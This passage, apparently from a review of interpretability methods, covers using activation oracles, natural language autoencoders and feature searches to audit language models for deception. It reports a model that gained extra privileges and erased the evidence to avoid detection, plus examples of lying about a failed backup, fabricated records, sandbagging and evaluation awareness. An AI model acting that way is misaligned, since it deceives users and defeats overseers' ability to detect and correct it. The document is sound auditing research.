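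The annotators' manual always assigned the lowest score to "yes" and "certainly". That makes sense for a request about weapons, but a lie can consist entirely of such words.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about activations. For each training example, another language model writes an instruction, such as "talk like a pirate", along with a question about it and the answer. The researchers record the activations of the model under study as it processes a prompt containing the instruction. The decoder learns to produce the answer from these activations and the question.

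Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes/no questions about sentiment, truth and other properties of a text, and a task of predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. To query the resulting oracle, an auditor writes a prompt with a placeholder for each activation v, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the placeholder's own activation h to

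h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This keeps the direction of v but discards its length, so the oracle can't distinguish a strong activation from a weak one in the same direction.

In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The question, "What is the secret word in this text?", assumes that there is one. For each secret-keeping task, the researchers wrote two questions and reported the one that did better on separate validation prompts. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model has a secret can't select questions this way.

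Karvonen and colleagues used a neutral question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", for models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. An auditing agent given the answers scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject but did not detect that anything was wrong. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

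### Changing the question

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of the effect of wording. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there. The model nearly always recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. For 16 such answers, Jo gave an oracle the activations from the words stating the recommendation and changed only the question put to the oracle.

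| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The sample is small, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 2 against 11. An auditor who asked only the first question could have concluded that the activations didn't contain the recommendation.

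The third question names the possible answers, so the oracle could have scored well by favouring one of them. To check, Jo asked it about unrelated text, such as recipes and computer code. Of 23 clear answers, 19 were "drive", so the oracle's "walk" answers were real evidence, though a "drive" answer would have meant little. If the oracle had favoured "walk" just as strongly, it would have scored about 13 out of 16 without any information.

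The order of the options can also affect the oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeating the question with the options reversed and averaging the two results. Suppose the score for "evaluation" is the sum of the evidence x, an order effect o and a general preference w for that word. The two orders give x + o + w and x − o + w, so the average is x + w. Averaging removes the order effect but leaves the preference, which can be estimated from unrelated text, as Jo did.

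Questions about a suspected problem can also produce false alarms. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers gave Qwen3 32B complete problems and versions that lacked a necessary fact, then asked an oracle about passages worded identically in both cases. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 comparisons, and reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. An auditor who tested only the incomplete problems would have seen a similar rate and could have mistaken it for partial success.

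An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers asked about topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop paper on this work, recommends this no-activation comparison as a standard check.

Giving the oracle a list of possible answers may help when one of them is right. On 15 four-option questions about why a model's reasoning changed, the oracle chose the correct reason 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the nearby words. That is a difference of about three questions, and the auditor has to think of the right option in advance.

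Asking the model a question sometimes works worse than giving it a statement to continue. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted activations from scientific documents into the prompt of an ordinary Qwen3 model that had no oracle training. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead began "The following is a scientific abstract", the model's continuation contained information about the topic.

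### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method, which trains two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a short description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation, AR(z). Both first learn from descriptions written by another language model. Further training then minimises

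1 − cos(AR(z), h),

so a description is good if the reconstructor can recover the activation's direction from it.

Anthropic has used these descriptions in audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations called the removal an attempt to avoid detection.

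Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "honest" and "deceptive" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but a search for "deceptive" would return honest passages. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes the fluent English to the initial training and a penalty added during later training. Denamganaï found evidence of private conventions in one of two autoencoders, but those conventions didn't explain the larger problem, which was accuracy.

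To test accuracy, Denamganaï gave a language model a description and several short accounts of the conversation it came from. One account was true and the others changed one or two details. The measure of success was

gain = (score − score with shuffled descriptions) / (perfect score − score with shuffled descriptions).

The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92–100% when the language model read the conversation directly. Replacing the description with an oracle's answer to a generic request gave 19%, and the logit lens gave at most 7%. The descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from than at getting that conversation's details right.

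Denamganaï also compared accounts using the reconstructor instead of a language model. For Qwen, the true account gave a gain of about 18% in its original wording but no significant gain when paraphrased. In the same study, when a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, a linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

An auditor with thousands of descriptions still has to choose what words to search them with. Bazzani and Mossing used 32 phrasings to ask Qwen3-8B about an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The advantage didn't depend on one well-chosen question, though some phrasings may have worked better than others.

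Bazzani and Mossing also tested for cases where the model had knowingly invented a fact. Revealing descriptions included the phrases "mock license records" and "fake wallet audit results", which a search for the word "deception" would miss. They used a language model to recognise such phrases, so they did not need exact matches, but the result depends on the instructions given to that model.

### One lie, three kinds of error

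The earlier example, where the model reports a failed backup as a success, shows how these errors differ. A vocabulary readout might include "failed", which isn't on any list of hazard terms. Adding the word would flag this lie, but it would also flag honest reports of failure.

If the auditor asks an oracle "Is the assistant lying about the backup?", the question already contains the accusation. A "yes" is useful only if the oracle usually answers "no" when the backup did finish. A false "yes" is the easiest of the three errors to measure, because the auditor can ask the same question about honest reports.

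A free description might mention an invented status message or only computer backups. If it mentions only backups, the auditor can't tell whether the model failed to represent the lie or the verbaliser left it out. Asking directly about the lie might recover the omitted information, but the question could again be leading.

### From words back to components

None of these readings identifies which neuron or feature produced the result. For a vocabulary readout, the auditor can calculate this using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. Let z_i be the activation of feature i and d_i its decoder direction. If u is the vector for a word, and the rescaling in the final step is held fixed, feature i contributes an amount proportional to

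z_i · (u · Jd_i)

to the word's score. Ranking the features by this amount gives a top-k list for the word. Part of the score may come from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which no feature accounts for.

With an oracle, the auditor can remove one feature at a time from the activation and measure how much the log-odds of "yes" change. When many features are active, estimating these changes from the gradient g of the log-odds with respect to the activation takes less computation. The estimate for each feature is z_i · (d_i · g). Pan and colleagues use gradients from a question and its answer to control a model. "Is the model lying?" and "Is the model hiding something?" have different gradients, so the top-ranked features can differ even if the oracle answers "yes" to both. Karvonen and colleagues designed their oracle to accept a feature's direction as input, so an auditor can also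 ask about a candidate feature directly.

An auditor can also search for features with a natural language autoencoder, whose reconstructor turns text into a vector. The auditor can delete one claim from a description, reconstruct an activation from each version, and list the features whose directions are close to the difference between the two activations. Repeating this with the claim reworded would show how much the list depends on the phrasing. Given the results for paraphrased accounts, the two lists could differ considerably.

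Each of these rankings explains a score, an answer or a reconstruction rather than the audited model's behaviour, so the auditor still has to test the top features by steering.

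## Making a safety search less dependent on its wording

The wording of any query affects which components a search flags, but an auditor can design the search so that no single phrase decides which ones get examined. A workable procedure has seven steps.

1. Define the trait and list its subtypes.
2. Write several queries for each subtype before looking at any results.
3. Run the queries through more than one kind of search.
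4. Combine the lists.
5. Run control queries about unrelated traits, and drop components that score about as high for those.
6. Test the remaining components on new text and by steering.
7. Report the queries and how far their lists overlapped.

No known study has tested the whole procedure. Experiments on model internals support some of the steps, while others come from research on document search.

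| Remedy | Where researchers have measured its effect |
|---|---|
| Separate treatment of subtypes | Model internals (deception probes) |
| Several wordings of each query | Document search; image classifiers, for averaged templates |
| Rank fusion | Document search |
| Several search routes | Document search, with mixed results |
| Control queries | No known measurement |
| Planted traits | Model internals, for comparing tools but not wordings |
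| Fresh paraphrases | Model internals |
| Steering | Model internals |

### Defining the trait and writing the queries

"Deception" covers behaviours that may have little in common inside a model, and probes matched to one kind of deception often beat a general probe. The best match isn't always obvious. Natarajan and colleagues found that instructions about concealment worked particularly well for detecting deliberate underperformance, which an auditor might have looked for under "lying". For an office assistant, the kinds of deception might be stating falsehoods, leaving out facts the user needs, fabricating evidence and pretending to be unable to do a task.

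A written definition also leads to better queries. Breuer (2024), in *Data Fusion of Synthetic Query Variants With Generative Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write queries for topics in four collections of news articles. Breuer ran ten queries per topic through BM25, a standard keyword search, and merged the ten lists of results. The table shows nDCG@10, which is higher when the top ten results are relevant and the most relevant come first.

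| Collection | Topic title as the only query | Ten queries written from the title | Ten queries written from a full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core17 | 0.372 | 0.426 | 0.522 |
| Core18 | 0.389 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| Robust04 | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.535 |
| Robust05 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.442 |

On every collection, more than half of the total gain came from the description. The comparison didn't test a query written from the description on its own, so some of that gain may come from better queries rather than from having ten of them. An auditor who asks a language model for "ten synonyms of deception" should expect a smaller gain than one who gives it a paragraph on what counts as deception and what doesn't.

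A few queries seem to be enough. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) trained a model to write search queries and found that going from one query to two gave the largest improvement, 6.7% on average. Breuer found that ten queries did better than three, but a hundred did little better than ten. Some topics got worse regardless of the number of queries.

Writing the queries before searching stops the auditor from keeping only those that return the expected features. Queries added later are still useful, since an unexpected feature label may suggest a better phrase, but the auditor should record them separately as exploratory.

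### Adding words to a query

Query expansion is an older remedy, in which software adds related words or whole passages to a single query. For example, "deception" might become "deception, lying, misleading, concealment". This clearly helps in keyword search, where a document that contains "misleading" but not "deception" otherwise wouldn't match the query "deception".

Expanding a query helps less reliably in embedding search. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of expanding queries with a language model on nine collections. Methods that improved keyword search often helped embedding search less, or made it worse, when given the same expanded queries. An embedding already places related words close together, so adding them may contribute little. Label search also uses embeddings, so auditors have better reason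 to run their phrases as separate queries than to join them into one. Separate queries also give auditors separate lists to compare.

Expansion is also risky for specialist terms. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem. For example, a language model without context might expand "sandbagging" with words about flood defences.

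A better encoder would reduce the problem, but newer ones haven't removed it. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* that encoders built on large language models handle typing errors better than older ones do, but that synonyms still reduce the quality of their results. The clearest sign of a fragile encoder was a high average cosine similarity between its embeddings of different texts. An auditor choosing between encoders can calculate this from a few hundred feature labels. It is only a warning sign, because training an encoder to spread its embeddings more evenly didn't consistently make it more robust.

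### Reciprocal rank fusion

Lists from different kinds of search are hard to combine because their scores have different scales. A cosine similarity of 0.4 and an activation of 14 can't be added in any meaningful way. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced for document search, uses only the ranks. The score of a component c is

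RRF(c) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of c),

where the sum runs over all the lists that contain c. A list that doesn't contain c adds nothing.

Suppose an auditor runs three wordings of a query and keeps the top 100 features for each.

| Feature | Ranks in the three lists | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10 | 1/68 + 1/69 + 1/70 | 0.0435 |
| B | 1, 30, absent | 1/61 + 1/90 | 0.0275 |
| C | 1, absent, absent | 1/61 | 0.0164 |

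Feature A ranks first overall, although it was not in the top seven for any wording. Feature C was the best match for one wording, but it ranks below any feature that was 61st for two wordings, which would score 2/121, or 0.0165.

When the lists are short, RRF orders features mainly by how many lists they appear in. If the auditor fuses up to seven top-10 lists, a feature's ranks within those lists only break ties between features that appear in the same number of lists.

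Cormack and colleagues chose the number 60, which has no theoretical basis, in a pilot experiment that fused 30 configurations of a search engine. Other values hardly changed the quality of the fused ranking. The choice can matter more with only three lists. In the example, replacing 60 with 3 gives feature A a score of 0.251 and feature B 0.280, which reverses their order. An auditor should therefore fix the constant in advance and report it.

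RRF isn't necessary when all the lists come from the same label search. The cosine scores are then on one scale, and averaging the query embeddings serves the same purpose, as it does for templates.

### How much fusion helps

Penha and colleagues directly tested whether fusion protects against bad wordings. They altered web queries in ten ways, including misspellings, automatic synonyms and changes of word order. With a BERT-based ranker on their first test set, the original queries had an average nDCG@10 of 0.645. The ten altered versions averaged 0.505 when used singly and 0.603 when fused, so fusion recovered about 70% of the loss. It recovered less on the second test set.

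Fusion does better when people write the variants. In *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations*, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2017) used 100 topics, each with 19 to 101 distinct queries from crowd workers. Across five search systems, the most popular query for each topic had an average nDCG of 0.400 over the full ranking. Fusing the lists from all the queries raised the average to 0.517. Their own fusion method, which gives more weight to high ranks than RRF does, did markedly better on this measure than older methods. For one system, it raised nDCG from 0.409 to 0.554, while two older methods reached about 0.50.

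The two studies probably got different results because their query variants differed in quality. A typing error adds noise, whereas a second person's query may contain a useful word that the first person missed. A colleague's phrasing is therefore likely to help an auditor more than mechanically substituting words from a dictionary.

### When to fuse and when to keep everything

Benham, Mackenzie and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting Search Performance Using Query Variations*, describe two of the reasons fusion can help, using terms from earlier work. In the "chorus" effect, several lists agree on an item, which is evidence that it is relevant. In the "dark horse" effect, one list is unusually good and the combined list should benefit from it. RRF with a constant of 60 is much better suited to the chorus effect, so if only one phrase captures how a model conceals mistakes, fusion may rank the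 feature it finds too low for anyone to examine.

For one of their systems, Bailey and colleagues compared their own fusion method with the best single query for each topic, picked in hindsight. Their method ranked the full list better, with an nDCG of 0.554 against 0.503. But the single queries did much better on a measure that mostly reflects the first few results, scoring 0.712 against at most 0.535 for fusion. An auditor couldn't pick the best query this way without already knowing the relevant features.

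The alternative is a union, which keeps every feature that any query returns. That includes feature C, but someone has to check every feature in the union. Four subtypes with five queries each, run through two kinds of search, give 40 top-10 lists. Their union contains between 10 and 400 features. At half an hour per feature, checking 400 would take 200 hours.

A union suits a first sweep, because a feature missed then won't be checked later, while a false lead only takes time to check. Fusing the lists within each subtype is a sensible way to decide what to check first. Lists for different subtypes shouldn't be fused, since there is no reason to expect features for forgery and flattery to appear together, and fusing would favour vague features that match everything. If a full union would take too long to check, the auditor can take the fused top 20 for each subtype and add the top three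 features from every individual list. This keeps features B and C in the example and adds at most 120 features for the 40 lists.

A final claim needs a stricter standard. For a claim such as "these are the features most closely associated with concealment", the fused list is the better starting point because readers can see that the result doesn't depend on one convenient phrase. But not every claim needs agreement between wordings. If a feature found by only one query then passes tests on new text and with steering, its rank under the other queries no longer matters.

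An auditor who wants to report that a search found no sign of deception, however, needs the union of the results from all the query wordings, because the reliability of that claim depends on how much the search covered.

### Combining different kinds of search

Label search and example-text search have different weaknesses, so a feature that both return is less likely to be an artefact than one that label search alone returns for two synonyms.

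Goodfire's documentation for Ember describes another method that needs no query, a neighbours function that takes a feature and returns the ones nearest to it. After confirming one relevant feature, an auditor could use this function to find others with unhelpful labels, if the tool compares the features' directions rather than their labels.

Research on document search suggests keeping the lists from different routes separate at first. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) combined keyword and embedding search results on seven document collections. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) ranked relevant documents lower than the better of the two original lists did on 20–40% of queries. On average, RRF beat embedding search alone on only two collections, where keyword and embedding search were about equally good. On the other five, keyword search was weaker and made the fused list slightly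 worse than embedding search alone.

Fusion hurt results most often when only one search method found anything relevant. When Chauhan and Agarwal gave embedding search 70% of the weight in a combined score, the fused list did worse than keyword search on 87–95% of the queries for which only keyword search had a relevant document in its top ten. They couldn't reliably predict from a query's characteristics whether fusion would hurt its results. An auditor who fuses a good label search with a poor example-text search could have the same problem, with no known answers to check the results against.

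Combining two search methods doesn't necessarily make results more stable under rewording either. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compared embedding search with a combined search that used reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), testing both on the original queries and three rewordings.

| Wording | Embedding search | RRF |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.780 | 0.828 |
| Conversational | 0.690 | 0.763 |
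| Semi-technical | 0.703 | 0.715 |
| Keywords | 0.804 | 0.808 |

RRF did better with every wording but was about as sensitive to phrasing as embedding search, with best and worst scores 0.113 apart, compared with 0.114. To reduce that sensitivity, the auditor has to vary the wording as well as the search method. Bailey and colleagues found that fusing five search systems on a single query raised average nDCG only from 0.400 to 0.442, much less than fusing different queries did. Those systems all searched the text of documents, though, and label search and example-text search differ far more from each other.

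### Control queries

Some features score well for almost any query about behaviour. An auditor can find them with control queries, which match the real queries in style and length but describe unrelated traits, such as impatience, generosity, recklessness and prejudice. The auditor then compares each feature's scores on both sets of queries. The scores in this example are invented.

| Feature label | Average score for deception queries | Highest score for any of 19 control traits |
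|---|---|---|
| Ethical problems in AI behaviour | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Concealing a mistake from a superior | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The first feature has the higher score for deception but isn't specific to it. A simple rule is to keep a feature only if it scores higher for deception than for every control trait. If an unrelated feature were equally likely to score highest for any of the 20 traits, it would pass one time in 20, so about five of every 100 such features would pass.

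That rate is too optimistic for features already on the list, since they got there by scoring well for deception queries. The auditor can reduce the bias by setting aside some deception queries and using only those for the comparison. Some bias will remain, because a feature that scores well for one synonym will often score well for another.

The highest score that any feature gets for a control query would be too strict a cut-off for the deception search. If the control query is about generosity, for example, the model may well have a generosity feature, which should score highly.

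Control queries deal with vague labels and the influence of shared phrasing, including any that remains after null subtraction. They don't separate deception from discussion of deception, so a feature for betrayal in novels would still be flagged. To exclude it, the auditor can add closer controls, such as "a story about a liar" or "an honest report of a fraud". In example-text search, matched honest passages serve the same purpose.

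### Searching models with a planted trait

An auditor can test a search properly only on a model whose trait is already known, such as the models with planted traits in the auditing game and AuditBench. Once steering has shown which components carry the trait, the auditor can calculate recall for each wording, search route and method of combining lists. Recall shows whether a wording finds the right features, which overlap between lists does not.

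The auditor needs several planted traits, because a single trait might happen to suit one wording. AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours. With that many traits, one wording would have to beat another on at least 12 to reach the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided sign test, since 11 wins give p = 0.057.

The people writing the queries shouldn't know how the researchers described the trait during training, or they may repeat the same words and make the search look better than it is. Even with that precaution, a planted trait can differ from one that arises naturally. Training a model on examples of concealment may create a neat, unusual direction that a search finds easily, or one that an SAE trained on the original model can't represent. A good result therefore shows that the search can work, but not what its recall would be on an ordinary model.

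### Testing components on fresh paraphrases

The auditor next tests whether a component responds to the trait when it is expressed in words that weren't used to find the component. Someone who hasn't seen the queries writes new passages, preferably with help from a different language model, and pairs each deceptive passage with a similar honest one. The auditor then records how often the component is active on the deceptive passages and on the honest ones.

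The auditor has to test the same feature throughout, because repeating the search on the new passages might return a different one, which wouldn't show whether the original had failed. Jayabahu's comparison of fixed and retrained probes showed how misleading this can be. A repeated search is still worth running as a separate test.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If a feature is active on 16 of 20 deceptive paraphrases, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. Twenty paraphrases are enough to reject a feature that responds to only one stock phrase, but too few to justify relying on a feature as an alarm.

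This test checks whether a component depends on the wording of the original examples. The new passages may still share habits of the person or model that wrote them, and a component can pass by responding to the topic if the honest passages are poorly matched. A component may also fail because a more specific feature has absorbed part of the concept, rather than because it depends on the original wording.

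### Steering

Steering tests a feature by its effect on the model, so the wording of the feature's label no longer matters. If strengthening a feature labelled "articles and linking words" makes a model confess, as in the lying game, the auditor can count that effect despite the unrelated label. The auditor should try both strengthening and weakening each feature, since weakening an inactive feature does nothing. They should also compare the effect with that of equally strong changes to randomly chosen features. Without that comparison, they could mistake a general loss of ability for a reduction in deception.

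The wording of the test scenarios also affects the results. A feature might change how a model answers "Did you finish the task?" but not how it responds to "Give me a status update". Testing several scenarios with several phrasings reduces this risk. Measuring deception without relying on a language model to judge it, such as by comparing the model's report with the log file, also helps.

Steering can't recover a component that no query returned. A component that fails a steering test can still be useful in a monitor if it passes the tests on new text, because a feature may indicate that a model is deceiving someone without causing the deception.

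### Reporting the search

A report should give enough detail for another auditor to repeat the search. It should include every query, even those that returned nothing useful, as well as the templates, the encoder, the model that wrote the labels, the SAE, the list length, the cut-offs and the tie-breaking rule.

It should also give the overlap for each pair of wordings within a subtype, and separately for each pair of search routes. Bailey and colleagues instead used rank-biased overlap to compare each query's list with the fused list, then averaged the results for each topic. The average was below 0.25 on about a quarter of topics and above 0.5 on only about 12%, even though all the queries for a topic expressed the same need. Low agreement is therefore common in ordinary document search too.

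With only a few queries, comparing each list with the fused list overstates agreement, because each list contributed to the fused one. If no feature appears in more than one of three top-10 lists, RRF fills its own top ten with three or four features from each. Each list then has an overlap of 0.18 or 0.25 with the fused list.

Overlap also needs a baseline. If two deception queries have an overlap of 0.40, that could reflect their shared meaning or a group of features that appear for everything. The overlap between deception queries and control queries helps to separate these. One possible correction is

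(overlap between synonyms − overlap with controls) / (1 − overlap with controls).

The corrected figure is 0.39 if the overlap with controls is 0.02, but only 0.14 if the overlap is 0.30. In the second case, most of the apparent agreement is unrelated to deception.

Bailey and colleagues found that consistency correlated only weakly with the quality of the first few results, so a high figure doesn't show that a search is accurate. The auditor should therefore also report how many components they tested and how many failed. For example, an auditor might report that 40 lists produced 212 features, 61 of these passed the control threshold, nine were active on at least 15 of 20 new deceptive passages and rarely on the honest ones, and three of the nine changed the model's behaviour under steering. If only one query found one of those three, the auditor should report that and name the query.
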